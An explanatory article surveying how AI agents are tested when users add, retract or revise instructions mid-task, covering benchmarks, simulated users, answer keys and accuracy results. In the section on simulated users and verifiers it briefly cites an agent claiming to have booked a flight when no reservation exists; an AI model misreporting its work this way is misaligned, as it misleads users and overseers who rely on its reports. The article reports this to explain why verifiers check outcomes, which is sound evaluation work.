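# Changing or interrupting an AI agent's instructions in mid-task: how it is tested and what the tests show

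## What a mid-task instruction change is

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It takes an action, such as searching the web, filling in a form, editing a file or running code, then reads the output and chooses the next step, until it returns a final result. This can take minutes or hours, and meanwhile users remember a detail, spot a mistake or change their minds. A mid-task instruction change ("instruction change" for short) is a message the user sends after work has begun that changes what counts as success or adds information the agent needs to succeed.

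Researchers test agents by changing or interrupting their instructions mid-task and checking whether the finished work fits the updated request. The field is young. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) presented its customer-service test as the first designed for goal shifts in mid-conversation. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) listed eight benchmarks with shifting goals besides its own.

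### What an agent carries through a run

An agent run is one attempt at a task, from the first request to the final result. During a run, a program called the harness passes the model's tool calls to the outside world and returns the results. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. This matters for interruptions because the harness can determine when a new message reaches the model.

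Halfway through a run, the agent has a conversation history, a plan, intermediate results and an altered environment, all built to fit the first request. The conversation includes every earlier request, even those the user has since taken back. The plan may be a written list or only a direction that the model's reasoning has taken. The intermediate results might be a shortlist or half a function, and the agent has altered the environment by typing into fields, saving files or placing orders. A stale plan is any plan, intermediate result or state of the environment that fitted the old request but no longer fits the current one.

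The environment is the easiest part to overlook. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was comparing walking and driving times on a map site when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a Pittsburgh attraction. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" field and so compared times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the site recalculate the route before answering.

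A repeatable test of an interruption needs a simulated user to interrupt the agent and a verifier to check the result. A simulated user is a script or language model that plays the user's part. Researchers use one because real people are slow and rarely interrupt the same way twice. Rana and colleagues give their simulated user an ordered list of goals that the agent never sees: prove your identity, go through your transactions, dispute a charge. A verifier is the program or rule that decides whether the final result is correct. If the task is to change something in the world, the verifier should check whether the change happened rather than rely on the agent's closing message. In Anthropic's example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

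### One hotel search, three changes

*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows the difficulty with a small example. An agent looking for a hotel has run a search and filtered the results by location and then by rating. It is about to rank the remaining hotels when the user sends a message.

If the user says "also check the reviews", that is an addition, which adds a requirement to the existing ones. The finished steps remain valid, and the agent has one more to do. "Never mind the fancy options" is a retraction, which withdraws a requirement. The rating filter has removed hotels that the user would now accept, so the ranking has to cover a wider set. "I'd rather be near the airport" is a revision, which replaces one detail with another. The location filter is now wrong. The rating filter's output is wrong too, even though the user never mentioned ratings, because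 the filter ran on hotels in the wrong part of town.

An agent can respond to a changed instruction by starting over, which gives a correct answer but discards work that is still useful. It can also ignore the change and answer a question the user has dropped. Working out which earlier results are still valid is harder than either.

If the request is treated as a set G of requirements, the three changes are edits to that set. An addition turns G into G ∪ {g}, a retraction turns it into G \ {g}, and a revision turns it into (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) bases its benchmark, IntentFlux, on these edits. A tester can always compute the final request by applying them in order, however the agent interpreted the conversation. Editing the set is easy, but by the time the user withdraws a requirement, it may have shaped a plan, a choice or an interim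 conclusion, and these remain after the requirement is deleted.

Real messages do not always fit the notation neatly. "Never mind the fancy options" could just as well add a new requirement, that luxury hotels be excluded. When Chowdhury had a language model classify 150 paraphrased changes, it misclassified ten. All ten used the same ambiguous remark, "that's more than I need", which was meant as a retraction but which the model classified as a change of preference.

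Unlike in the hotel example, an addition can invalidate earlier work if the agent has already guessed the missing information. The Randyland message is an addition in Zou and colleagues' scheme, but it made a completed form field and a computed route wrong.

### Other things users say in mid-task

In a task switch, the user moves to a different but related task, and some of the earlier details still apply. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) gives the example of someone who has been looking for a restaurant and now wants to book a table. The hotel agent's user might ask it to find a flight first, in which case the city and dates still apply but the star rating does not. The agent can fail by forgetting the dates or by continuing to search for hotels. Rana and colleagues illustrate the second failure with an agent that was still listing bank transactions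 two turns after the customer had asked to do something else first.

Corrected information replaces a fact that the user got wrong, such as the date of the conference, while the purpose of the trip stays the same. Zou and colleagues classify corrections as revision, which they define as the user fixing a mistake in the first request. Chowdhury's traveller made no mistake and simply prefers the airport now, but the agent has to discard the old value in both cases.

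A contradictory follow-up is an instruction that cannot be followed together with an earlier one, often given without any mention of what it cancels. In one example from *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, a user asks for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles and then tells the agent to choose an overnight flight instead. The agent has to work out that the later message replaces the time of day but not the route. The benchmark also has a conditional form, in which overnight flights become acceptable if daytime ones cost more than $150 extra. The agent then has to look up the fares to find out which requirement applies.

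A demand to hurry shortens the time for a task without changing the goal. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, studied this in models that reason at length before answering, without using tools. Their "soft interrupt" is a message such as "Please answer faster", after which the model may keep reasoning. Their "hard interrupt" ends the reasoning and forces an immediate answer.

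An order to stop is different again, because the user may want only an end to the activity, with no answer at all. The harness is then responsible for most of what must happen. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), once a program accepts a stop, no tool may start and no new request may go to the model. Open requests for the user's approval must lapse, helper agents must stop too, and the model must later receive a true account of what happened. The tests reported there cover everything except the true account, where the harness fell short. When a stop closed a pending approval request, the model was told that the user had denied it and that it should not retry. *The Law of Stop* (2026) adds that no interruption undoes effects that an agent has already produced outside its own execution environment. For example, if the agent booked a room a second before the order arrived, the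 room stays booked.

Some messages should not change an agent's plan. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on an agent system of that name, lists the interventions its developers used in training. These include progress queries and unrelated side questions as well as corrected facts, new deadlines and orders to pause or cancel. The developers want the agent to answer a progress query briefly while it keeps working, and to alter the affected parts of its plan when it is given a new priority. Only a material change to the objective, the deliverables or the conditions for accepting them should open a new task, and even then the agent should keep any earlier work that is still valid. These are the developers' aims for the system, but they also suggest that tests should treat replanning after every message as just as serious a fault as ignoring every message.

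### Changed request, new information, changed world

Suppose the hotel shortlist turns out to be wrong halfway through the task. The user may have changed the request and now want a hotel near the airport. The request may be the same, but the agent has only now learned a detail about it, such as that the traveller uses a wheelchair. Or the world may have changed, for example because the best hotel on the list has just sold out.

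Tack and colleagues formally distinguish the first two cases. When a user who asked for a good restaurant in New York adds "I am vegan", the user's intent stays the same and the agent only learns more about it. When the user moves the search from New York to Brooklyn, the intent itself changes. Katsuno and Mendelzon drew a similar distinction for knowledge bases in 1992. They called a response to a changed world an "update" and a response to new information about an unchanged world a "revision". Researchers who build agent benchmarks use "revision" differently.

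Each case calls for a different response. A changed request usually makes the agent's plan obsolete but leaves its observations valid. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose user decides, while the model is still reading the repository, to keep the existing programming interface and change only the code behind it. The agent needs a new plan, but everything it has read about the repository is still true. When the world changes, the requirements still hold but the observations are out of date. The hotel agent should check again what is available, and should not relax the user's rule about location because a hotel has sold out. Searching again with the old filters does not help, however, if the user has moved to the airport.

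When a user adds information about an unchanged request, the agent's earlier work may never have been what the user needed, even if it matched every word the user had said. The agent perhaps should have asked, a question that doesn't arise when a hotel sells out. Zhang, Chao and colleagues build their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, around the fact that users often communicate badly, and they connect this to real changes of mind. Most tests announce a change in full, but the simulated users in Drift-Bench++ can change their minds silently and reveal the new wish only in part unless the agent asks. The agent's understanding of the request then becomes outdated without any clear message to react to. A correct response in such cases includes a well-placed question, but the simulated users have limited patience for questions.

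*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, turns these distinctions into separate rules for success. If a hidden constraint is revealed, the goal and the verifier stay the same, and the agent must meet the constraint. If the user corrects an earlier belief or piece of code, the agent must apply the correction, keep to it and finish the unchanged task. If the user revises the goal, the verifier changes too, and the agent must meet the new goal and any old requirements that still apply. If a colleague edits the code during the task, the request stays the same, and the agent must complete it without destroying the colleague's work.

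Some benchmarks do not fit a single case. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) gives agents household tasks with hidden constraints, some from the world and some from the user, and reveals them when the agent's plan violates them. The constraints exist from the start, so the agent is learning about a fixed situation. An agent also cannot always tell which case it is in. A traveller who says "near the airport" may have had a new idea or may have forgotten to mention it earlier. The right hotel is the same either way, but the distinction affects how the agent's earlier work should be judged and whether it missed a chance to ask.

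### Why a fixed goal cannot show it

If the request stays the same throughout a test, an agent that settles on a plan at the first message and never rereads the conversation can score as well as one that checks every step against the latest instruction. Wu and colleagues call the premise behind such tests the "frozen world" assumption. Rana and colleagues find it in τ-bench, an earlier benchmark with simulated retail and airline customers whose goals stay fixed. A high score there is evidence that an agent can carry out a plan, but it doesn't show whether the agent can abandon one when the request changes.

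The added message must also change the correct answer. If a user asks for the best-rated hotel in town and then adds that it must be beside the airport, an agent that ignores the update will still pass if the best-rated hotel happens to be there. Wu and colleagues write this condition as a*(q) ≠ a*(q, u), where q is the original question, u is the update and a* is the correct answer. An agent that fails after the change may have been unable to complete the task anyway, so Huang and colleagues insist on knowing how the same run would have ended without the change.

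Typically, the tester takes a task with a checkable result, writes an opening request and a change to it, and confirms that an agent that ignores the change will fail. The agent starts work on the opening request. At a chosen point the simulated user delivers the change, and the agent continues with its conversation, its plan and the environment it has already altered all left in place. The verifier checks the final result against the current request, and the tester judges the outcome against a comparison run. In the strictest design, the two runs are matched continuations, which start from the same saved point in a single run, one with the change and one without.

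## Writing a change whose result can be checked

A benchmark task comes with an answer key. For a school mathematics problem the key is a number, and for a coding task it is a set of tests that the program must pass. Once the user changes the request, the key may no longer apply. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. If the user then says that 3 melt every 15 minutes, Jay needs 7.5 hours, but the answer in the key is still 5.

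A tester can write a second answer key for the changed task. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a web browser, defines one set of acceptable final website states for the task before an update and another for the task after it. The tester can then choose any change but must write a new key for each one, which for software means writing new tests. The tester could also ask a language model to grade the answers, but then the test is only as reliable as the grader.

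The easier solution is to keep the benchmark task unchanged as the user's final request and invent a different request to come before it. In the snowball problem, the user would first say that 3 snowballs melt and then correct this to 2. The final answer is still five hours, so the original answer key still works.

Laban and colleagues used a simpler form of this. They cut benchmark questions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message, so the user never said anything wrong. Zou and colleagues also built their web-navigation interruptions by working backwards from tasks with known answers. Tack and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure for inventing earlier tasks as well as earlier mistakes.

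### From one question to a conversation

Tack and colleagues represent what the user wants at any moment as a state (f, C, R, y). The function f is the task, such as finding a restaurant. C holds its arguments, such as the city and the cuisine, and R is the part of C that the user has already revealed. The correct answer, y, may be a number, a query result or a suite of tests.

Three transitions lead from one state to the next. A reveal only enlarges R, a revision gives a revealed argument a new value, and a task switch changes f but keeps some arguments, so that Cₜ₋₁ ∩ Cₜ ≠ ∅. The scheme has no separate retraction, so the user can replace the city or move to another task but cannot just drop the city requirement.

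Each test is built backward from its final state. A language model, GPT 5.1, extracts the function f\* and arguments C\* from the benchmark question. Together with the known answer y\*, these fix the final state as (f\*, C\*, C\*, y\*), with every argument revealed. GPT 5.1 then generates the earlier states. For a revision, it replaces one value with a plausible wrong one, which the user will state first and correct later. For a switch, it writes an earlier task whose answer would naturally lead the user to the real question, and it can repeat this step to make a chain. For a reveal, it doesn't need to make anything up, since the user only has to hold back some of the real arguments.

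A scheduling program spreads these events over the conversation under five main rules:

1. The last message must leave the user asking exactly the benchmark question, with all its details revealed.
2. The first message must contain a task and at least one detail.
3. No message may contain two tasks, or both the invented and the real value of the same detail.
4. The user may switch tasks only after revealing every detail of the current one.
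5. Each invented task must come before the switch to the real one, and each invented value before its correction.

A conversation with g switches and p revisions therefore needs at least 1 + g + p user messages. Any additional messages only reveal details.

Tack and colleagues give an example from BrowseComp+, a set of research questions that each combine several clues. The user wants the name of an ancient village that belongs to a National Historic Landmark. The landmark dates back to A.D. 1350, has a trail of 1,100 to 1,500 feet, and lies 34 to 36 miles by air from Santa Fe Regional Airport. GPT 5.1 extracts the request for the name as the function and the three clues as arguments, and it suggests A.D. 1400 as a wrong date. It also suggests earlier tasks, such as asking which landmarks near Santa Fe managed by the National Park Service protect ancestral Pueblo sites. It adds some details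 that belong only to that task, such as access for day visitors. If the two tasks share the landmark's date, the rules allow the following conversation.

| Message | Transition | Task now in force | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening request | Find Park Service landmarks near Santa Fe that protect ancestral Pueblo sites | Dates back to A.D. 1400 (invented); federal heritage programme; Santa Fe area; archaeology from before European contact |
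| 2 | Reveal | The same | Adds day visits and walking routes |
| 3 | Task switch | Name the ancient village | Keeps A.D. 1400; adds the trail's length and the distance from the airport |
| 4 | Revision | The same | A.D. 1400 becomes A.D. 1350 |

After the fourth message, the user is asking the benchmark question, so its original answer key applies. The main experiments use each transition twice, which makes seven messages including the first.

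Each message contains only what is new. The last one here would contain little more than "Wait, I need to correct that" and the right date. An agent that reads only the latest message would not know that the user is looking for a village.

The invented earlier task must not change the final answer. If the right landmark were closed to day visitors, for example, the detail in the second message could lead the agent to exclude it. Tack and colleagues have GPT 5.1 solve the final task with and without the details that belong only to the earlier one. They keep the conversation if the two answers agree, or if the answer with the extra details matches the answer key. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a dialogue benchmark, has a similar safeguard. Its designers fix the answer, then insert between 5 and more than 40 irrelevant turns and check that none changes or reveals it. In one dialogue the answer depends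 on the user being in seventh grade, so no inserted remark may imply that the user is an adult.

### The change has to matter

The update must change the correct answer. When there are several updates, the tester should check that leaving out any one of them would also change the correct answer. Zou and colleagues applied this necessity condition to their interruptions and reviewed every message by hand.

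A writer can easily produce a change that fails the condition. Suppose the user first says that Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with his brother, then corrects this to his sister. The correction is natural and revises a detail, but the answer is five hours either way. If 30 changes in a set of 100 are like this, an agent that solves every opening request and ignores every change scores 30%. Someone who saw only the score would think the agent had adapted in almost a third of the tasks.

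To check whether an agent can pass a task without the update, a tester can withhold the update and mark the agent's work against the final request. When Zou and colleagues did this, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 50 of 165 retraction tasks, 22 addition tasks and 4 revision tasks. Retraction tasks are especially easy to pass this way because a retraction loosens the request, and an answer that meets the stricter original often meets the looser version too.

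Huang and colleagues run code to check each scenario before they accept it. A continuation that ignores the change must fail, and at least one valid recovery must pass. The second requirement excludes changes that make the task impossible. For the website benchmark DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues also exclude "revisions" that are only pieces split off from the original instruction.

The check by Tack and colleagues is weaker. They prompt GPT 5.1 for a wrong value that leads to a different answer, but their verification step only confirms that the model swapped one value and left the rest of the sentence intact. In the village example, an agent that misses the corrected date still has the trail's length and the distance from the airport, which may be enough to find the right village. The problem is probably smaller in GSM8K, where changing a number usually changes the result. In BIRD-SQL, where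 the agent turns a question into a database query, a tester could check whether the answer changes by running the original and altered queries and comparing the results.

### How far accuracy fell

Tack and colleagues tested nine models on 200 GSM8K problems, 100 BIRD-SQL questions, 100 BrowseComp+ questions and 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to fix real issues in software projects. They compared accuracy at the end of the seven-message conversation with accuracy when the user asked the original question in one message.

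The clearest result comes from GSM8K. Every model scored at least 95.5% on the single message and lost between 16 and 22 percentage points in the conversation. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5%, which is 37 more wrong answers out of 200. The models can almost always solve these problems, so the drop is unlikely to be due to an inability to do the arithmetic.

The losses varied more on BIRD-SQL and BrowseComp+. On BIRD-SQL, they ranged from 3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 23 for DeepSeek V3.2, and GPT 5.5's score fell from 80% to 71%. On BrowseComp+, GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 lost 3 points each, while DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 36% to 15%.

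On SWE-bench Verified, GPT 5.5 fell from 86% to 80%, a difference of three tasks out of 50, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 had solved 72%, 84% and 56% of the tasks from a single message, but all three fell to 0%.

These zeros are poor evidence about whether the agents understood the changes, because an agent that followed every change but ran out of tool calls would also score zero. Tack and colleagues link the collapse to agents running out of calls. Agents could make 100 tool calls per user message. They used fewer than 4 in 100 to run or edit code and the rest to look through the repository. The researchers raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which reached it more readily, so the models did not all work under the same conditions.

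The coding test also differs from a usual interruption, because the harness passes on the user's next message only after the agent submits its work. The agent therefore has to revise work it considers finished, and the test doesn't measure how it would react to a message that arrived halfway through an edit.

### Which changes cost most

Tack and colleagues also ran the three transitions separately and in combination. The table gives their accuracy figures for GPT 5.5, in per cent.

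| Changes in the conversation | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single message) | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two task switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Two revisions and two switches | 84.5 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 80.0 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

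Revisions alone lowered GPT 5.5's score by at most four points, and on SWE-bench it solved two more tasks with them. Switches lowered its score most on GSM8K and BIRD-SQL, by 11.5 and 15 points. On those two benchmarks, switches also lowered GPT 5.1's score by 11 and 13 points, while revisions lowered it by no more than 1.5.

Tack and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a switch requires the model to disregard more of what came before. That fits their separate finding that GPT 5.1 was worse at stating the user's current request after a switch than after a revision. But the switches in this test also change much more than the revisions do. A revision changes a single value in an otherwise identical sentence, while a switch replaces the whole question, and the earlier task adds details that are irrelevant to the final answer. The results therefore show that models cope well with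 small corrections, but not how they would cope with a revision that upset half the plan, such as moving a whole trip to another city.

BrowseComp+ is the exception, because revealing the clues gradually lowered GPT 5.5's score there by 19 points, far more than switching did. Laban and colleagues found that models given part of a question tend to guess the missing details, propose an answer too early and then rely on it. An agent that settles on a candidate before it has all the clues could fail in the same way. Oddly, GPT 5.5 did better with all three transitions (57%) than with reveals alone (46%). This may be because the agent could make up to 50 searches per message, so the longer conversation gave it many more searches in total.

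Adding more kinds of change did not always lower scores. On BIRD-SQL, GPT 5.5's score rose from 65% with switches alone to 68% with revisions added and 71% with all three kinds. But Tack and colleagues also varied the number of changes of a single kind on GSM8K. Accuracy fell gradually as the number increased, for every kind and all four models they tried, and it fell fastest with switches.

### Separating the change from the longer conversation

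The seven-message conversation differs from the single message in wording and length, as well as in changing the instructions partway through. Any of these three differences could lower the score.

To test the effect of the wording, Laban and colleagues joined their separate pieces back into a single message. Models kept 95.1% of their original score on average, but their score fell by 39% when the same pieces arrived one at a time. Tack and colleagues report no such test, so rewording may explain some of their gap. It can hardly explain most of the gap on GSM8K, because conversations that contain only reveals use the same kind of reworded details, and in those GPT 5.5 scored three points lower and GPT 5.1 one point lower.

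To test whether a longer conversation lowers the score, Tack and colleagues gave GPT 5.1 a four-message GSM8K conversation with one transition of each kind, and it scored 87.0%. It scored 87.5% when they added three messages that repeated earlier ones, and 82.0% when the three extra messages made further changes instead. This suggests that the changes lower the score, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one model on the easiest of the four benchmarks, and the difference is about ten problems. Repetition may also help the agent by reminding it of what the user said. Laban and colleagues found that restating everything so far in each message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 65.3%.

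Zhang and colleagues ran a better control for their benchmark IntentFlux. They stated the final request in the first message and followed it with neutral confirmations that nothing had changed, so that these conversations had the same number of turns and about the same message length as those with changes. The score was 0.734 on this control, 0.778 with a single message, and 0.469 in the conversations with changes. Length alone therefore explains little of the loss. The researchers point out that the control does not separate the effects of different kinds of edit or wording. It also gives the agent the complete request at the start, so part of the remaining gap could come from having to assemble the request over several messages.

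*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) adds a comparison that these tests lack. Its benchmark, Intent-Eval, has 414 tasks, each with versions in which the user clarifies something, accepts a change, or considers a change and rejects it. For comparison, each of these versions also has a single-message version with the same final requirements. The rejected changes catch an agent that simply adopts the most recent value it has seen. The backward conversations of Tack and colleagues would not catch such an agent, because the latest value in them is always the right one.

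The work an agent has done before a change may also affect the result. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed this factor by showing coding agents the whole history of a request before they began work in a fresh copy of the repository. Every history ended in the same requirements. One kind stated them once, and the other four repeated them, split them over several messages, replaced an old rule or cancelled a temporary one. Average success was 78.8% when the requirements were stated once and 78.7% across the other four kinds.

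The same study found that 35 of 100 successes with the direct request turned into a failure under at least one of the other four histories. If every run had an independent 79% chance of success, about 61 of the 100 would have failed at least once in four further runs. Plain repetition, in which no requirement changes, also produced more failures (19) than replacement (8) or cancellation (13). With only five underlying tasks, *SpecPath* cannot settle whether reading a revised request is hard in itself, but it gives little sign that it is. In the conversations of Tack and colleagues, the agent responds after every message, so by the end it must also deal with its own earlier answers.

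### What the last answer leaves out

Backward construction gives a verified answer only for the last request. The invented requests before it generally have none, so Tack and colleagues score the agent only at the end, which they present as a tradeoff for cheap, automatic marking. When an agent fails after six changes, its score doesn't show which one it missed. The score also doesn't show whether the agent adapted at once or continued the old task for three messages first.

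Marking earlier answers as well as the last one would help. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), which concerns models that interpret images, uses a judge to record every turn in which the model proposes an answer. The first correct turn shows when the model found the answer, and the final turn shows whether the model kept it. If the request itself changes, each turn needs its own answer key. *GitHarness* (2026), on agents with changing requirements, allows for this with a final verifier and optional verifiers for individual turns. In DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues define a milestone for each revision, such as a completed search, which a tester can recognise from the state of the website. BIRD-SQL could supply intermediate answers with little effort, because the altered database queries still run.

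The original key can also miss code left over from an abandoned request. The tests in SWE-bench check that a program does what the issue asked and that existing functions still work. An agent could therefore leave an unwanted feature in the code and still pass, as long as the feature didn't interfere with the behavior being tested.

The last request is always a public benchmark question, which may have been in a model's training data. If so, the model could answer correctly without having followed the conversation. This would inflate both scores, perhaps the single-message score more, because that version keeps the question's original wording. In that case, the difference between the scores would overstate how much the changes lower performance.

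## Scripting the simulated user

Once a tester has a change and an answer key for it, the simulated user has to deliver the change. The tester can write every message in advance, so all agents receive the same words in the same order, but then the user can't respond to what the agent says. If the hotel agent asks for the travel dates, the next message may be "I'd rather be near the airport", and the agent has to guess the dates. The tester can instead describe the scenario to a language model and let it play the user freely. That user will answer the question about dates, but it may mention the airport too early, never mention it, or accept a hotel in the wrong place.

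In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in about 50 conversations with users simulated by two small models. In a third of the failures, the user mixed up parts of its goal, for example by asking to return two items when it should have returned one and exchanged the other. In 23%, it contradicted its instructions, in one case by inventing the credit card details it was supposed to lack. In the remaining failures, some users left before the agent had replied, and others ran out of messages or got stuck on one impossible request. Any of these errors can make an agent appear to ignore a change it never properly received.

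### Fixed messages

The tester can read a fixed message before the run and knows that every agent will get it. Tack and colleagues use rules to word their messages, which has the same advantage. Such messages suit tasks in which the agent works alone for a long time and has little reason to ask questions.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for chat models, found that recording a responsive user's messages to one model and replaying them to another distorts the results. The test used scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation. When the failing model received the messages recorded with the passing model, it passed 45.8% of the time. When the passing model received the messages recorded with the failing model, it failed 54.2% of the time. Replaying a model's own recorded messages changed only 3.6% of verdicts, so chance explains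 little of the effect. Each recorded message was a reply to what the first model said, so it may help or mislead a model that said something else. Messages written without any particular model in mind avoid this problem, but they still can't answer a model's questions.

### A list of goals with triggers

Rana and colleagues fix the order of the user's goals and let a language model choose the wording. Each task in their benchmark has a `goal_shifts` field that contains `goals`, an ordered list of labels, and `required_shifts`, the number of goal changes. In one banking task, the customer wants to unlock a card and then dispute a charge, so the labels are "cards" and "dispute" and `required_shifts` is 1. A validator rejects any task in which `required_shifts` is not one less than the number of goals.

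The simulated user moves to the next goal after events such as four user messages on the same goal, a helpful step by the agent, or the agent's question "anything else?" A user who waits for that question changes the subject when the agent has finished, so there may be no outdated plan to abandon, whereas after four messages on one goal the agent may well still be working. Testers studying interruptions should therefore record which event prompted each change.

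*The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) uses a stricter rule. The simulated user moves to the next stage only when the agent has satisfied the current one, and otherwise asks a follow-up question. This keeps the stages apart, but an agent stuck on the first stage never faces the change, a problem the four-message limit avoids.

A `known_info` field lists the facts the user may disclose. In the banking task, these are the customer's name, phone number, date of birth and email address, and the details of a $149.99 charge. The task also lists what the customer doesn't know, such as how long a dispute takes. Only the agent can use the bank's tools.

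Each task also assigns the user one of five personas, which the simulator receives as part of its instructions. In the detailed definitions, each persona brings up a new goal in its own way.

| Persona | Character | Typical opening for a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| EASY_1 | Patient and friendly, needs guidance | "Oh, I just thought of something else" |
| EASY_2 | Warm, organising things for a family | "My spouse just reminded me" |
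| MEDIUM_1 | Efficient business customer | "While we're at it" |
| MEDIUM_2 | Careful with money, compares options | "Speaking of saving money" |
| HARD_1 | Nervous and apologetic | "Oh no, I just realized" |

The benchmark's overview describes some of the personas differently. There, EASY_2 is easily distracted, MEDIUM_2 is a curious learner, and HARD_1 is suspicious and demands proof. The detailed versions are mostly about flights, which may explain the mismatch. Anyone reusing the personas should check the exact text that the simulator receives, because a suspicious customer and a nervous one would test an agent in different ways.

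The published sample run of the banking task shows how a declared sequence can fail. The simulated user asked in its first message for the card to be unlocked and the dispute to be filed, so the goal never changed during the run. The task instructions list both goals together, and the model playing the user stated them together. A program that withheld the second goal until the trigger fired would have prevented this. The user later falsely claimed to have already given the transaction details and told the agent to check the notes. When the dispute tool returned an error, the user asked about wire transfer limits, which appear nowhere in the task.

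### Tracking what the user has done

A list of goals gives the order of events, but the language model still has to remember what it has said and what remains. Mehri and colleagues give that job to a separate tracker, which works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o divides the written goal into parts. Each part is a task objective, a requirement, a preference, a fact about the user's profile, or a policy on how the user behaves.
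2. Every part gets a starting status. Objectives and requirements start as "incomplete". Preferences start as "misaligned" until the user expresses them, while profile facts and policies start as "aligned".
3. After each exchange, a judge model updates every part separately. An objective can become "complete", or "attempted" if the user did enough but the agent or the system prevented success. If the user breaks a policy once, that policy stays "misaligned".
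4. The simulator reads the conversation and the latest statuses, then writes the next message.

The simulated user's next message uᵢ now depends on the set of statuses Sᵢ₋₁ as well as the conversation so far, Cᵢ₋₁. The formula changes from uᵢ = U(Cᵢ₋₁) to uᵢ = U(Cᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ₋₁).

Mehri and colleagues tried this with five models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and on 150 difficult goals based on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about travel and restaurant bookings. Their score was the share of goal parts that ended with a successful status, averaged over the five categories. The tracker raised the score in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and task set and lowered it in three. The largest gain was 5.4 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on the airline tasks. Gemma-3-27B lost 9.1 points on the MultiWOZ goals.

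Repeating the user's goal before every message, without any statuses, helped about as much as the tracker. The average score over the 15 combinations was 81.4% for an ordinary prompted user, 82.7% with the tracker and 82.8% with the repeated goal. The tracker beat the reminder in ten combinations, but Gemma's and Llama-3.1-8B's results on the MultiWOZ goals cancelled that advantage in the average. The scores also come from the same kind of tracker that guided the user, which may favor the tracked user. Training helped more than tracking alone. Qwen-2.5-7B's score on the MultiWOZ goals rose from 61.3% to 75.4% after it was trained on tracked conversations and then with rewards based on the tracker.

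*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later retested the goal-state tracker, with less favorable results. A judge model scored simulated users on consistency, obedience to their policies, progress toward their goals and correct format. Across six models and three domains, users with the tracker scored below plainly prompted users in 14 of the 18 model-domain combinations. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to trackers that rewrite the user's state as free text, which lets errors accumulate.

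Their own simulator keeps a stack of things the user still has to deal with, with the most immediate on top. Before each message, a language model chooses from four operations. PUSH adds an item, POP removes a finished one, MODIFY changes a pending one and WAIT leaves the stack alone. This simulator scored higher than the plainly prompted user in 15 of the 18 combinations. With the largest model on retail tasks, the score rose from 73.1% to 91.3%. The same team designed both the simulator and the score, but that gain is large.

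MODIFY is also a natural way to represent a change of mind. Mehri and colleagues have no equivalent, since none of their statuses means "replaced" or "withdrawn". Some of their MultiWOZ goals instead write the change as a condition. In one example, the user looks for a cheap swimming pool but, if it turns out to be in the east, wants a moderately priced one in the west. The agent therefore receives the change only if it first finds the cheap pool in the east.

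### Rules choose what to say, a model words it

Chen and colleagues leave less to the language model. Their simulated user, BRIDGE, works from a scenario file containing an opening message, facts and constraints, and an ordered list of aims. Each aim specifies which facts the user may disclose at that stage. Checks reject scenarios in which the opening or the early aims reveal the final request or the expected decision.

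On each turn, a language model first reads the latest reply and identifies what it asks for, what is still needed for the current aim and whether the reply violated a constraint. Fixed rules, applied in a set order of priority, then determine the user's response, which might be to correct the reply, supply a missing fact, add pressure or move on to the next aim. Finally, a language model words that response to fit the persona. The rules are the same for every model tested, so two replies that have the same effect on the current aim get the same kind of response, even if they are worded differently.

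Chen and colleagues compared BRIDGE with two simpler simulated users on 40 scenarios. The prompt-only user received the whole scenario and chose what to disclose and when. The preassigned-action user followed instructions written for every turn before the conversation, and the language model only chose the wording. All three used the same underlying model and talked to the same chat model. The researchers read the conversations and passed those in which the user made the intended final request, disclosed every critical fact, and did not contradict itself or give away the answer. The prompt-only user passed in 3 of 40 scenarios, the preassigned-action user in 14 and BRIDGE in 35.

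In one scenario, the simulated user is supposed to ask for a weekly communication plan. A live call is set for 4:30 p.m. on a day when the user leaves the office at 4:15, and a good plan has to deal with this conflict. The prompt-only user began to end the conversation and never asked for the plan. The preassigned-action user asked for it but left out the departure time, so the chat model could not detect the conflict. The BRIDGE user stated both times and then asked for the plan. Scheduling the user's actions in advance is therefore not enough if the language model that words them can leave out a crucial fact.

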